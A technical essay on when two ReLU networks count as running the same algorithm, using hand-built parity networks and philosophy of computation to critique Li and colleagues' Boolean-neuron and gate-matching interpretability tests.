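MACCHIATO beat the trained MLP in settings 6 to 9 and lost in the other seven. Its largest win is in setting 8, where K equals the number of bits that matter, so a single round can capture the whole function. Those eight bits have 256 combinations, and 1,000 random rows miss about five of them. Since the table came from coin flips, no method can infer the missing entries, and even a learner that knew the right eight bits would average about 99.1%. MACCHIATO's 0.993 is therefore about as good as the data allow, but it is not an exact match, because about 230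 of the 32,768 rows are still wrong. The score also depends on a helpful choice of K.

The trained MLP scored 0.727 in the same setting, probably because it had too little training data. In Setting 3, which uses the same kind of function with 4,000 training rows, the trained MLP scored 1.000. The two settings are not perfectly comparable, because each MLP has the same widths as its compiled counterpart.

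In settings 10 and 11, as in the SBC experiment, training uses the complete table. The trained MLPs reached 1.000 after one pass through it, which took about eight seconds in setting 10. MACCHIATO ran for 14 minutes in that setting and reached 0.918. In both settings K is two less than the number of bits that matter, so MACCHIATO has the same kind of difficulty as with majority at K = 2.

Setting 2 is more informative about how a trained MLP works. The network trained on 1,000 of the 4,096 rows and got practically all the others right, although about 10^932 functions fit the training data. A lookup table of whole rows could not do this, and the network's answers must depend very little on the six irrelevant bits. But the six relevant bits have only 64 combinations, and each appears in about 16 training rows. The network could have memorised those 64 answers or could compute them with something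 like logic gates, and its accuracy on the withheld rows would be the same either way.

Knowing a network's architecture as well as its score still doesn't identify its algorithm. In setting 3, Espresso on all bits and the trained MLP both reached 1.000 accuracy. MACCHIATO's compiler accepts any OR of ANDs, so it could turn Espresso's formula into a second ReLU MLP that matches the trained one on practically every row. We would know the compiled MLP's algorithm but not the trained one's, and that knowledge would apply only to the compiled weights. Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest starting further gradient training from a compiled MLP, but they warn that this training may invalidate its certificate.

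## What it means for two networks to run the same algorithm

To conclude from equal scores that two networks work in the same way, one needs three premises:

1. Both networks get every row of the task's truth table right.
2. If two networks get every row right, they compute the same function on bit strings.
3. If two networks compute the same function, they run the same algorithm.

Premise 1 is a measured result, and it holds for any task on which both networks reach exact match. Premise 2 is true by definition. Premise 3 is false because the lookup and counting networks for majority are a counterexample.

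A weaker version of premise 3 might be true. Perhaps gradient descent always produces the same algorithm when it trains two networks on the same truth table, even though a person can build others by hand. Equal scores are no evidence for this claim about training, because the scores would also be equal if the two networks had learned different algorithms.

The counterexamples need not be tiny. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two count to detect duplicates, which is enough because ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include them all. They turned each procedure into 100 networks with different weights and architectures, and all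 600 were more than 96% accurate. Since 96% accuracy is short of an exact match, a smaller task gives a clearer example.

### Three networks for parity

The parity of a bit string is 1 if an odd number of its bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For three bits it equals x1 XOR x2 XOR x3. At least three quite different ReLU networks compute it.

LOOKUP has one hidden unit for each row where the parity is 1, and adds them up:

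ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

These units detect 100, 010, 001 and 111, in that order.

COUNTING needs only the number of 1s, s = x1 + x2 + x3. Its output is the XOR formula from MACCHIATO's compiler:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

CHAIN has two hidden layers and takes the bits in turn. Its first layer computes

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1), c = ReLU(x3)

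On bits, a + b equals x1 XOR x2, and c is a copy of x3. The second layer treats a + b and c as the first layer treated x1 and x2:

d = ReLU(a + b − c), e = ReLU(c − a − b)

The output is d + e. Here are the hidden activations of all three networks on all eight rows:

| x1 x2 x3 | LOOKUP | COUNTING | CHAIN: a, b, c | CHAIN: d, e | Output of each network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
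| 001 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The outputs are exactly 0 or 1 even before thresholding, so no measure of accuracy on bit strings can separate the networks. Fractional inputs can, as with the majority networks:

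| Input | LOOKUP | COUNTING | CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | ½ | ½ |

COUNTING gives the same output for two halves as for a single 1, because s = 1 in both cases. CHAIN takes the difference between x1 and x2, which is 0 for two halves.

The argument from equal scores fails even if "the same function" means the same output for every real-valued input. The networks then compute different functions, so they don't refute premise 3, but premise 2 becomes false, because getting every row of a truth table right doesn't establish that two networks agree on every real-valued input.

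The networks also grow at different rates as the number of bits, n, increases. LOOKUP needs one hidden unit for each of the 2^(n−1) rows with parity 1. COUNTING needs n hidden units, ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1), ..., ReLU(s − n + 1), with output weights 1, −2, 2, −2, and so on. CHAIN adds a layer for each extra bit. Each layer has two units for the current XOR and one unit to copy each bit that later layers need, which makes n(n + 1)/2 − 1 hidden units altogether.

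| Bits | LOOKUP units | COUNTING units | CHAIN units | CHAIN hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 54 | 9 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 20 | 209 | 19 |

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. His example was a cash register. At the top level, it adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The middle level covers how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure using very different machinery.

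The three parity networks are the same at Marr's top level and could all run on the same chip, so they differ at the middle level. But a single network can be described in many ways at that level. One description is the full list of weights, which fixes every arithmetic operation. Another is "count the 1s and check whether the count is odd", which leaves out most of the arithmetic. Marr's levels don't specify how much detail two networks must share for their algorithms to count as the same.

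The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn faced the same problem when he compared computer models with minds. He called a model weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. He illustrated the difference with arithmetic in his lecture notes *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998). Computers use binary numbers and special-purpose operations, so a program can match a pupil's answers without explaining how the pupil gets them.

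Strong equivalence depends on what counts as a single step. Pylyshyn calls the basic operations available to a system its functional architecture (*Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, 1984). A system runs an algorithm directly only if each elementary step of the algorithm is one of these operations. If it has to assemble a step from smaller operations, it is emulating another architecture, and the algorithm runs on the emulated one.

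Whether the parity networks run the same algorithm depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one ReLU unit, the three networks follow three different procedures. If a step is an XOR gate, CHAIN performs two steps, and the other two networks can't be described this way. If a step is the parity of three bits, each network performs one step, so all three run the same algorithm. That last choice is too coarse because it hides everything we wanted to compare. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem-solving, that the essential work may happen inside an operator that the theorist has treated as basic. Newell and Simon also warned against steps that are too small. For example, someone who lists CHAIN's weights one at a time can easily miss that it computes an XOR.

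Pylyshyn could not observe mental steps, so he looked for indirect evidence. People can describe their thoughts while solving a problem, though they leave things out and rationalise. Their mistakes can be more revealing. Researchers explained children's apparently random subtraction errors by working out the detailed rules that would produce them. Similarly, a network's wrong answers on withheld rows can rule out some algorithms.

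How effort grows with the input is also evidence of whether two systems run the same algorithm. A hash table retrieves an item directly by its name, so a lookup takes about the same number of steps however many entries there are. A Turing machine has to move along a tape, so when it emulates the lookup, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Pylyshyn calls two procedures complexity-equivalent if their effort varies with the input in the same way, and he treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. His version of the test is also stricter than ordinary usage, because it distinguishes between two searches that scan the same list in different orders, which many computer scientists would call one algorithm.

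Reaction times can't help identify an MLP's algorithm, because an MLP performs the same number of operations on every input, but researchers can read all its activations. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argued that timing and similar evidence cannot decide between models of human thought unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state, and that psychologists therefore need to study the brain as well. Researchers routinely do the equivalent with artificial networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only computing resources limit what researchers can observe and manipulate in these networks. However, a complete record of the activations isn't enough to determine which of them make up a step in the algorithm.

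### Why no single definition fits

Computer scientists disagree about when two programs run the same algorithm, even for ordinary programs whose instructions they can read in full. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition that would group programs by algorithm, not just by the function they compute. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists.

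Their first example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The usual modern version takes remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The version closer to Euclid's own repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, giving (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). Mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, even though the second takes more steps and requires no division.

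Translating both versions into a simple low-level language may not settle whether they are the same algorithm, as Blass and colleagues show. On a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions can turn into the same program without any argument that they were the same algorithm to begin with. The weights of a neural network are similarly low-level. CHAIN computes the distance between x1 and x2, and then the distance between that result and x3. On bits, distance is XOR, so the same weights fit both an arithmetical and a logical description.

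Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program outputs a long string that a second program reads. A computer can store the string, or it can recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. Storing the string is faster, but recomputing it saves memory. Blass and colleagues observe that a programmer with tight limits on time or memory would have to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both could call the difference an implementation detail. Likewise, the parity networks are interchangeable for a user who supplies only bits, but not for one who supplies sensor readings between 0 and 1.

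Even with one judge and one purpose, "runs the same algorithm as" may not be transitive, meaning that program A could match B, and B could match C, without A matching C. Blass alphabetises exam papers by dividing them into stacks of about three to six, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This method is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if there is only one stack. Changing the stack size by one hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. The kind of definition Shore wanted requires a transitive relation, because it puts each program in exactly one group.

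The same thing happens with network weights. Put LOOKUP and COUNTING side by side in one network with seven hidden units, and let the output be

(1 − t) × LOOKUP + t × COUNTING

LOOKUP and COUNTING are both right on every row, so their blend computes parity exactly for every t from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the blend is LOOKUP with three unused units, and at t = 1, it is COUNTING with four unused units. No step of 0.01 in between seems to change the algorithm. The network's answers on fractional inputs do change, but the value of t where this happens depends on the input. On (½, ½, 0), the blend outputs t, which crosses the 0.5 threshold at t = 0.5. On (½, ½, ½), it outputs t/2, which reaches the threshold only at t = 1.

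LOOKUP and COUNTING can still be clearly different algorithms even if the boundary between same and different is vague. But a claim that two algorithms are the same needs a stated level of detail and a purpose, and later proposals make such choices. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, uses a metric, a measure of distance, to address the question. Sun and Toneva use the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" for what they compare. An interpretation is relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and they call two networks that share one interpretively equivalent.

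### Differences that do not count

Some differences between networks can be ignored for almost any purpose, such as the order of the units within a layer. If we swap two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every later unit receives the same sum as before. LOOKUP's four units can be ordered in 24 ways, COUNTING's three in 6, and the units within CHAIN's two layers in 6 × 2 = 12.

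Another is the scale of a unit. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights was one example, and any positive factor k works as well as 2, because

ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z)

A negative k doesn't work, since ReLU would then keep the inputs that it used to turn into zero.

Because of these symmetries, comparing weights is a poor test of whether two networks run the same algorithm. Tests on individual activations can also fail. In LOOKUP, the unit for row 100 outputs 1 on that row and 0 on all others. After rescaling with k = 0.1, it outputs 0.1 and 0, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would classify it as never responding.

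In a debate about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) propose a similar requirement in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They propose that properties belonging to a system itself should stay the same when we relabel its variables, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the two axes of the graph.

Blass and colleagues also caution that changes that look trivial may not be. Renaming a program's variables normally doesn't change the algorithm, but if each name were as long as *War and Peace*, a real compiler would crash. Rescaling has a similar limit, because multiplying a unit's activation by 10^40 would overflow the 32-bit numbers that many networks use.

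Other changes are harder to classify. We could rewire CHAIN to combine x2 and x3 first and add x1 last. It would still XOR two bits and then XOR the result with the remaining bit, so a programmer might well call it the same algorithm. But its first layer would no longer contain x1 XOR x2, so anyone planning to read or alter that value would need to know about the change. For longer strings, we could also combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. With 16 bits, this takes 4 hidden layers instead of CHAIN's 15, although every operation is still an XOR.

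### Candidate criteria

One possible criterion is that two networks run the same algorithm if they compute the same intermediate variables. By this criterion, the parity networks clearly differ. CHAIN's first layer contains x1 XOR x2 as the sum a + b. No later layer could recover x1 XOR x2 from COUNTING's hidden activations, because they are the same for 100, where its value is 1, and 001, where its value is 0. The same is true of LOOKUP, whose hidden activations are the same for 000 and 011. The number of 1s can't be recovered from LOOKUP's hidden layer or CHAIN's first layer, because each gives 000 the same activations as an input with two 1s.

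The variable can be split across several units. CHAIN splits x1 XOR x2 between a, which is 1 only when the first two bits are 10, and b, which is 1 only when they are 01. Geiger and colleagues use the same pair of units in a hand-built network that compares two objects, and take equal activations in the two units to mean that the objects are the same. Variables can be spread more widely in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a similar task in which no set of whole units matched the proposed variables, but rotating the hidden layer's coordinates revealed them.

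If researchers can combine activations freely, they can find variables that the network never seems to use. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two pairs of bits, where the answer is 1 if the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. One Boolean circuit checks each pair and then compares the two results. Another checks the first pair and separately computes the answer from all four bits in one step, with no gate that checks the second pair alone. The bits in the second pair are equal exactly when the result of the first check equals the answer, so a suitable translation turns this circuit into the other one. With no limit on translations, and under mild conditions, every network would implement every algorithm.

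Geiger and colleagues accept such translations under a minimal notion of implementation, but they do not think every implementation gives a good explanation. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the same method to work with arrows, whereas a contrived translation gives us no basis for predicting what happens with arrows.

A second criterion is that the networks should respond in the same way to interventions, meaning changes that a researcher makes to the activations during a run. This tests whether the network uses a variable as well as whether someone can read it. The simplest intervention holds one hidden unit at 0. Applied to each unit in turn, it changes the following numbers of answers, after thresholding at 0.5:

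| Network | Rows changed, unit by unit |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| COUNTING | 4, 3, 1 |
| CHAIN | 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 |

Each LOOKUP unit handles one row. In COUNTING, silencing ReLU(s − 1) spoils all three rows with two 1s. In CHAIN, silencing c removes x3 and spoils every row where x3 is 1. Rescaling the units doesn't change how many rows are spoiled by silencing each one, and reordering the units only changes the order of these counts.

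But the test can also separate networks that most people would call the same. Suppose we replace each LOOKUP unit with three copies, each with a third of its outgoing weight. Silencing one copy leaves an output of at least 2/3, so no answer changes. We have to silence all three copies together to recover the original pattern. So the intervention should act on whatever represents a variable, which may be a group of units or a combination of their activations. More refined versions of the test, such as interchange interventions, insert values from a run on another input.

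The remaining criterion, similar to Pylyshyn's complexity equivalence, is that the networks scale the same way. It separates the three parity networks because their sizes follow different formulas. But a trained network has only one size, which isn't enough to determine a formula. Researchers can train networks on increasingly long strings, but training may find a different algorithm at each length. Size can still rule out some algorithms. A network with 100 hidden units that gets every row of ten-bit parity right cannot be running LOOKUP, which needs 512, but it could be running COUNTING or, with enough layers, CHAIN.

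## Two-valued neurons as a test of Boolean computation

Li and colleagues used a simpler criterion than any of these to compare their networks' internals. They counted how many different values each hidden unit produces over the whole truth table. A wire in a Boolean circuit carries only 0 or 1, so a unit that takes three or more values cannot be carrying only a single truth value.

### The definition

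They call the property Boolean neuronal representability, or BNR. A layer has it if, for each of its units, some one-to-one map sends the values that the unit takes to 0 and 1. With three values no such map exists, because two of them would have to share a label. For a single unit u, the definition therefore amounts to

the set {u(x) : x ∈ {0,1}^B} has at most two elements

A unit that outputs only 0 and 0.37 counts as two-valued, since we can relabel 0.37 as 1. A unit that outputs the sum x1 + x2 does not, because the sum can be 0, 1 or 2. A network's BNR density is the share of two-valued units in each layer, averaged over the layers.

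Computers store activations with small rounding errors, so Li and colleagues use two numerical versions of the test:

- The rounded version rounds each activation to six decimal places and allows at most two distinct results.
- The tolerant version splits a unit's activations at their median and takes the median of each half as a centre. The unit passes if every activation is within 0.001 of a centre.

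If "half" means half of the rows, a perfect gate can fail the tolerant version. For example, the AND of three bits is 0 on seven rows and 1 on one, so both halves have a median of 0 and the single 1 is far from both centres.

### The scores

| Network | First hidden layer, tolerant | All hidden layers, tolerant | All hidden layers, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MLP, neuron match | 0.115 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
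| MLP, soft parameter match | 0.107 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| MLP, total parameter match | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.195 |

The rounded version gives about 0.107 for the first hidden layer. Among the three groups of MLPs, the ones with the highest exact match have the lowest BNR, although they also differ in size.

Li and colleagues assign the SBC a score of 1 without measuring it, because every circuit sampled or decoded from an SBC consists of logic gates. But a soft SBC can fail the test. In the one that computes majority by averaging, for example, a unit that copies the average takes four values. So if the exact-match score of 0.971 belongs to the soft networks, the SBC's accuracy and its BNR score describe different objects. If it belongs to the decoded circuits, the table compares converted SBCs with unconverted MLPs.

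Li and colleagues conclude from the MLPs' scores that roughly 80% of the networks' units are "verifiably not computing any Boolean gate", and that this casts doubt on the networks' ability to reason. They define reasoning through a Boolean task as computing a Boolean function with a Boolean circuit. Their wider motive is safety. They cite evidence that trained models fail at multi-step problems, memorise many training examples and break down under adversarial prompts. They want an architecture with a certificate, a guarantee about its internal computation that holds for every setting of the weights.

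Wanting a certificate seems reasonable, since a perfect score doesn't determine which algorithm the network runs. But inferring that a network may not be reasoning because few of its units are two-valued assumes that a network can compute with truth values only if it keeps each one in its own unit. The counting network for parity already makes that assumption doubtful, and the test also has simpler problems.

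### Dead units and lookup units

A unit that outputs the same number on every row passes the test, which requires only that a unit take at most two values. ReLU networks often contain dead units, which output 0 on every row because their weighted sum is never positive. A network whose hidden units are all dead therefore has a perfect BNR score, even though it gives the same answer to every input.

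Li and colleagues call BNR their primary certificate partly because constant units inflated the score so much on their other test, which compares thresholded units with logic gates. But constant units also pass BNR, and they don't report how many of the passing units were constant.

In the first hidden layer, a unit whose weighted sum is different on every row of the truth table can pass only if it is positive on at most one row. If it were positive on two, it would have two different positive values there and a third value on some other row, so it would fail. A passing unit of this kind is therefore either dead, because it is positive on no row, or a detector for a single input, like the units of a lookup table. Almost any weights drawn at random give different sums on every row. Trained weights usually do too, though training could make some sums agree to six decimals, for instance by driving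 the weight of an irrelevant bit to zero.

So in a typical first layer, nearly all the two-valued units are either dead or fit for memorising one row. A unit that has learned a useful gate approximately will fail. Take

ReLU(a + b + 0.01c − 1)

This equals a AND b on all eight rows when thresholded at 0.5. Before thresholding, it also depends slightly on c, taking the values 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, so it fails both numerical versions of the test.

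The description of the code is ambiguous about whether the tolerant version splits the rows into equal halves. If it does, a unit that detects a single row will usually fail that version, just as the AND of three bits does. In that case, the nearly identical scores from the two versions would suggest that most of the passing units in the first layer were dead.

### What an untrained network would score

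Li and colleagues prove that two-valued ReLU units are rare among random ones. They consider a unit with no bias and B ≥ 3 independent random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and show that it passes with probability at most

(B + 2)/2^B

The proof uses only the rows that contain a single 1. On such a row, the unit outputs the weight of that bit, or 0 if the weight is negative. If at least two weights are positive and at least one is negative, the unit takes three different values on these rows. This argument covers all but B + 2 of the 2^B sign patterns. The exceptions are the pattern with no positive weights, the pattern with no negative weights, and the B patterns with a single positive weight.

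The true probability is lower. If all the weights are positive, the unit outputs 0 on the all-zeros row and several different positive values on other rows, so it fails. If exactly one weight is positive, the unit passes only when that weight is smaller in magnitude than all the others, which happens with probability 1/B. The total probability of passing is therefore 2/2^B, half from dead units and half from units that detect a single row.

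Real MLPs normally have biases. A common default is to draw the bias and the weights uniformly from the same interval around zero. The unit then passes when its second-largest weighted sum is at most 0, which means that

bias + (sum of the positive weights) − (size of the smallest weight) ≤ 0

Integrating over the possible weights gives the last column of this table.

| Input bits | Li and colleagues' upper bound, no bias | Exact probability, no bias | Exact probability, random bias |
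|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.077 |

The trained MLPs had BNR scores between 0.105 and 0.115 in their first hidden layer. An untrained network with random biases would score about the same on tasks with five or six input bits. Li and colleagues report neither the number of input bits in their tasks nor their MLPs' scores before training, so readers cannot tell whether training raised, lowered or did not change the share of two-valued units. Measuring BNR at initialisation would have been an easy control. Without it, the low first-layer score is weak evidence about anything the MLPs learned, since the paper's own proposition predicts low scores for untrained networks.

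Later layers must pass more often than the first, because the average over all hidden layers is nearly twice the first-layer score. One possible reason is that a later unit receives the previous layer's activations instead of the input bits. If several rows produce the same activations, the unit has the same output for all of them and so has fewer chances to take a third value. More dead units in later layers would also raise the pass rate.

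### The parity networks under the test

The hidden activations of the three parity networks are already listed, so scoring them is easy.

| Network | Values taken by its hidden units | BNR density |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | 0 and 1 in all four units | 1 |
| CHAIN | 0 and 1 in all five units | 1 |
| COUNTING | 0 to 3, 0 to 2, and 0 to 1 | 1/3 |

LOOKUP and CHAIN both get a perfect score, so BNR does not distinguish a table of answers from a sequence of gates. COUNTING scores lowest, though it has the fewest units and a rule that fits in one sentence. The gap widens with longer strings because only the last of COUNTING's n units is two-valued on n bits, which gives a score of 1/n. At ten bits, LOOKUP scores 1 with 512 hidden units, while COUNTING scores 0.1 with 10. The trained MLPs' first layers also scored about 0.1.

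BNR also does not depend on whether the network uses a unit. The blend of LOOKUP and COUNTING has seven hidden units, five of them two-valued, so it scores 5/7 at every mixing ratio. This is true even when the output weights on the four LOOKUP units are all zero and the network computes its output with COUNTING alone.

One could object that COUNTING deserves its low score because it does arithmetic instead of logic. But a small change of activation function removes the difference. Replace its ReLU units with three threshold units, where t1 is 1 if at least one input is 1, t2 is 1 if at least two are, and t3 is 1 if all three are. Parity is then

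t1 − t2 + t3

This network still counts the 1s and checks whether the count is odd, and it scores 1. The original COUNTING network contains the same three bits, but two of them are differences between neighbouring units, namely t1 = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) and t2 = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

Li and colleagues note that any MLP made of threshold units has a BNR density of 1, whether its weights are random or trained. Such networks are difficult to train by gradient descent because a threshold function has zero gradient almost everywhere. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, instead treat training as a constraint problem, with no loss to minimise. One set of constraints makes each unit's output consistent with its inputs and weights, and the other makes the values passed between connected units match. Every unit in the resulting networks has a value of exactly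 −1 or 1, so the networks would all have a BNR density of 1, whatever function they had learned.

### A certified network that fails

Ghoukasian and Kratsios, who co-wrote the SBC paper, have since built MACCHIATO, which compiles a learned Boolean circuit into a ReLU network with a certificate. These networks do not always pass BNR, but Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove which operation each part performs, so if any MLP counts as computing with logic gates, these do.

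The gates differ in how they fare under the test:

- NOT uses one unit, ReLU(1 − a), which is two-valued.
- AND uses two units. One takes the values 0 and 1, and the other is 0 on every Boolean input, so both pass.
- OR of two inputs uses ReLU(s), which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and fails, and ReLU(s − 1), which passes.
- XOR of three inputs uses the same three hidden units as COUNTING, of which one passes.

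Majority shows the effect in a whole network. With K = 3, MACCHIATO learns the pair-checking circuit in one round and compiles it into 15 hidden units. The OR adds up the three pair checks, which total 0, 1 or 3, so one unit takes three values and fails the test. The other 14 pass, including three that are always 0. If we compile the same circuit with Bates's gates, which build OR by negating NOR, every unit passes, so the two networks get different scores even though they implement the same circuit.

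Parity gives the opposite result. The shortest OR of ANDs for three-bit parity has one AND for each of the four rows of the truth table where the output is 1, and no two of those ANDs are true at once. The OR's inputs therefore never sum to more than 1, and the compiled network scores a perfect 1 as a lookup table.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's certificate covers groups of units, so they don't claim that every neuron has its own meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's inference, because if a pair of units can compute OR while one of them takes three values, then a three-valued unit is not evidence that logic is missing.

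### What a score supports

If a network has a perfect score, meaning that every hidden unit is two-valued, it can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit that matches it on every row. This is possible because, once each unit's values are relabelled as 0 and 1, each unit's bit is a function of the bits in the layer before it. The rewrite is useful because engineers have good tools for simplifying and checking Boolean circuits. But the gates may take input from every unit in the previous layer, and the circuit may be a table of memorised rows or may compute the wrong function.

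A score of 0.9 gives no comparable guarantee, because the exact value of a many-valued unit may affect the units that take input from it. Differences between partial scores, such as 0.107 and 0.209, are even harder to interpret without a count of the constant units and a comparison with untrained networks.

A low score rules out reading every hidden unit in a network as a statement that is either true or false. Li and colleagues showed that this reading fails for most units in their MLPs and works for a decoded SBC. To show that the MLPs reason less well, they would need other evidence, such as more mistakes on withheld rows, but their experiment withheld no rows.

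## Matching hidden units to logic gates

The unit ReLU(a + b + 0.01c − 1) fails the two-valued test, although it is an AND gate for practical purposes. Li and colleagues also ran a more forgiving test on their MLPs. They converted each hidden unit's activations into bits, then looked for a logic gate with the same truth table. More than half of the hidden units match a gate exactly, whereas only about a fifth are two-valued.

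### The procedure

Turning activations into bits requires a threshold. Li and colleagues use the unit's own activation on the all-zero input. If u(x) is the activation on input x, then

bit(x) = 1 if u(x) ≥ u(0), and 0 otherwise

For a unit in the first hidden layer, they compare these bits with each input bit, its negation, and each of the 16 two-input gates applied to every ordered pair of input bits. The unit's best match is the highest share of rows on which any candidate agrees with it. If that share is 100%, the unit is an exact hit.

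For a unit in a later layer, the candidates are the 16 gates applied to pairs of thresholded units from the previous layer. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Network | Exact hits, first layer | Best match, first layer | Exact hits, all hidden layers | Best match, all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, neuron match | 0.463 | 0.945 | 0.552 | 0.953 |
| MLP, soft parameter match | 0.466 | 0.941 | 0.559 | 0.953 |
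| MLP, total parameter match | 0.477 | 0.939 | 0.570 | 0.953 |

Li and colleagues first take these numbers to mean that many MLP units behave like gates once thresholded. They then plot which gates the units match exactly, and the constant TRUE is by far the most common. They warn that a high best-match score can come from trivial gates such as TRUE. They don't say why TRUE is so common, but its frequency follows from the threshold.

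### Why the test finds TRUE

On the all-zero input, u(x) equals u(0), so the bit is always 1. Eight of the 16 gates output 0 when both inputs are 0, so none of them can match exactly in the first layer. These eight are AND, OR, XOR, FALSE, the copies of a and b, a AND NOT b, and NOT a AND b.

ReLU makes this worse because its output is never below 0. If a unit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, all its activations are at least u(0), and its bit is 1 on every row. The test then reports TRUE, whatever the unit computes. This happens to ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the exact AND gate that Bates uses:

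| x1 | x2 | activation | bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A first-layer unit outputs 0 on the all-zero input exactly when its bias is zero or negative, so the test classifies every such unit as TRUE. If the bias is positive, the bit is 1 exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs, without the bias, is at least 0. This also rules out NAND and XNOR. NAND is 1 on both 01 and 10, so neither weight can be negative, but then the bit on 11 is 1, where NAND is 0. XNOR is 0 on both 01 and 10, so both weights must be negative, but then the bit on 11 is 0, where XNOR is 1. The only gates left are TRUE, NOR, NOT a, NOT b, a OR NOT b, and NOT a OR b.

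In later layers, the bits from the previous layer are also all 1 on the all-zero input, so a gate can match only if it outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1. This makes AND and OR possible again and rules out NOR and NOT. XOR cannot be an exact hit in any layer.

All twelve hidden units in the three parity networks output 0 on 000, so the test labels them all TRUE and gives LOOKUP, COUNTING and CHAIN perfect scores. It does little better on the 15-unit majority network that Ghoukasian and Kratsios' compiler produces, where every gate is known in advance. It correctly identifies the three units that negate an input bit but labels the other twelve TRUE. Nine of those twelve are not constant, and the other three always output 0.

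Li and colleagues name their source files but don't say where to find the code, so this derivation relies on their published definition. Their histogram supports the derivation. If the code used u(x) > u(0) instead, the bit on the all-zero input would always be 0, and TRUE could never be an exact hit.

### What an untrained network would score

Suppose the weights and biases start out uniformly distributed over the same interval around zero, as in the earlier calculation for two-valued units. About half of the first-layer biases are then negative, and the test reads those units as TRUE before any training. Some units with positive biases match a gate by chance. Adding up the probabilities of the six possible gates gives the expected share of exact hits:

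| Input bits | Exact hits in an untrained first layer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.521 |
| 6 | 0.509 |

The trained MLPs scored between 0.463 and 0.477, which is lower than an untrained network would score at any size. Since every unit with a zero or negative bias is a hit, more than half of the trained first-layer units must have had positive biases. Under another common default, which starts all biases at zero, the first layer would score 1 before training. The first-layer hit rate therefore mostly reflects the share of units whose biases are not positive, and it provides very little information about logic.

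### Why the best-match scores are high

Exact matches, which count as 1, also inflate the average best match of 0.94. Without them, the first-layer units average between 0.88 and 0.90.

Constant gates can reach that level on units whose bit is the same on nearly every row, just as a network that always outputs 0 gets nearly every row of a six-bit AND right. On a task with five input bits, a unit whose bit is 0 on three of the 32 rows agrees with TRUE on the other 29, for a score of 0.906, even though TRUE ignores the input.

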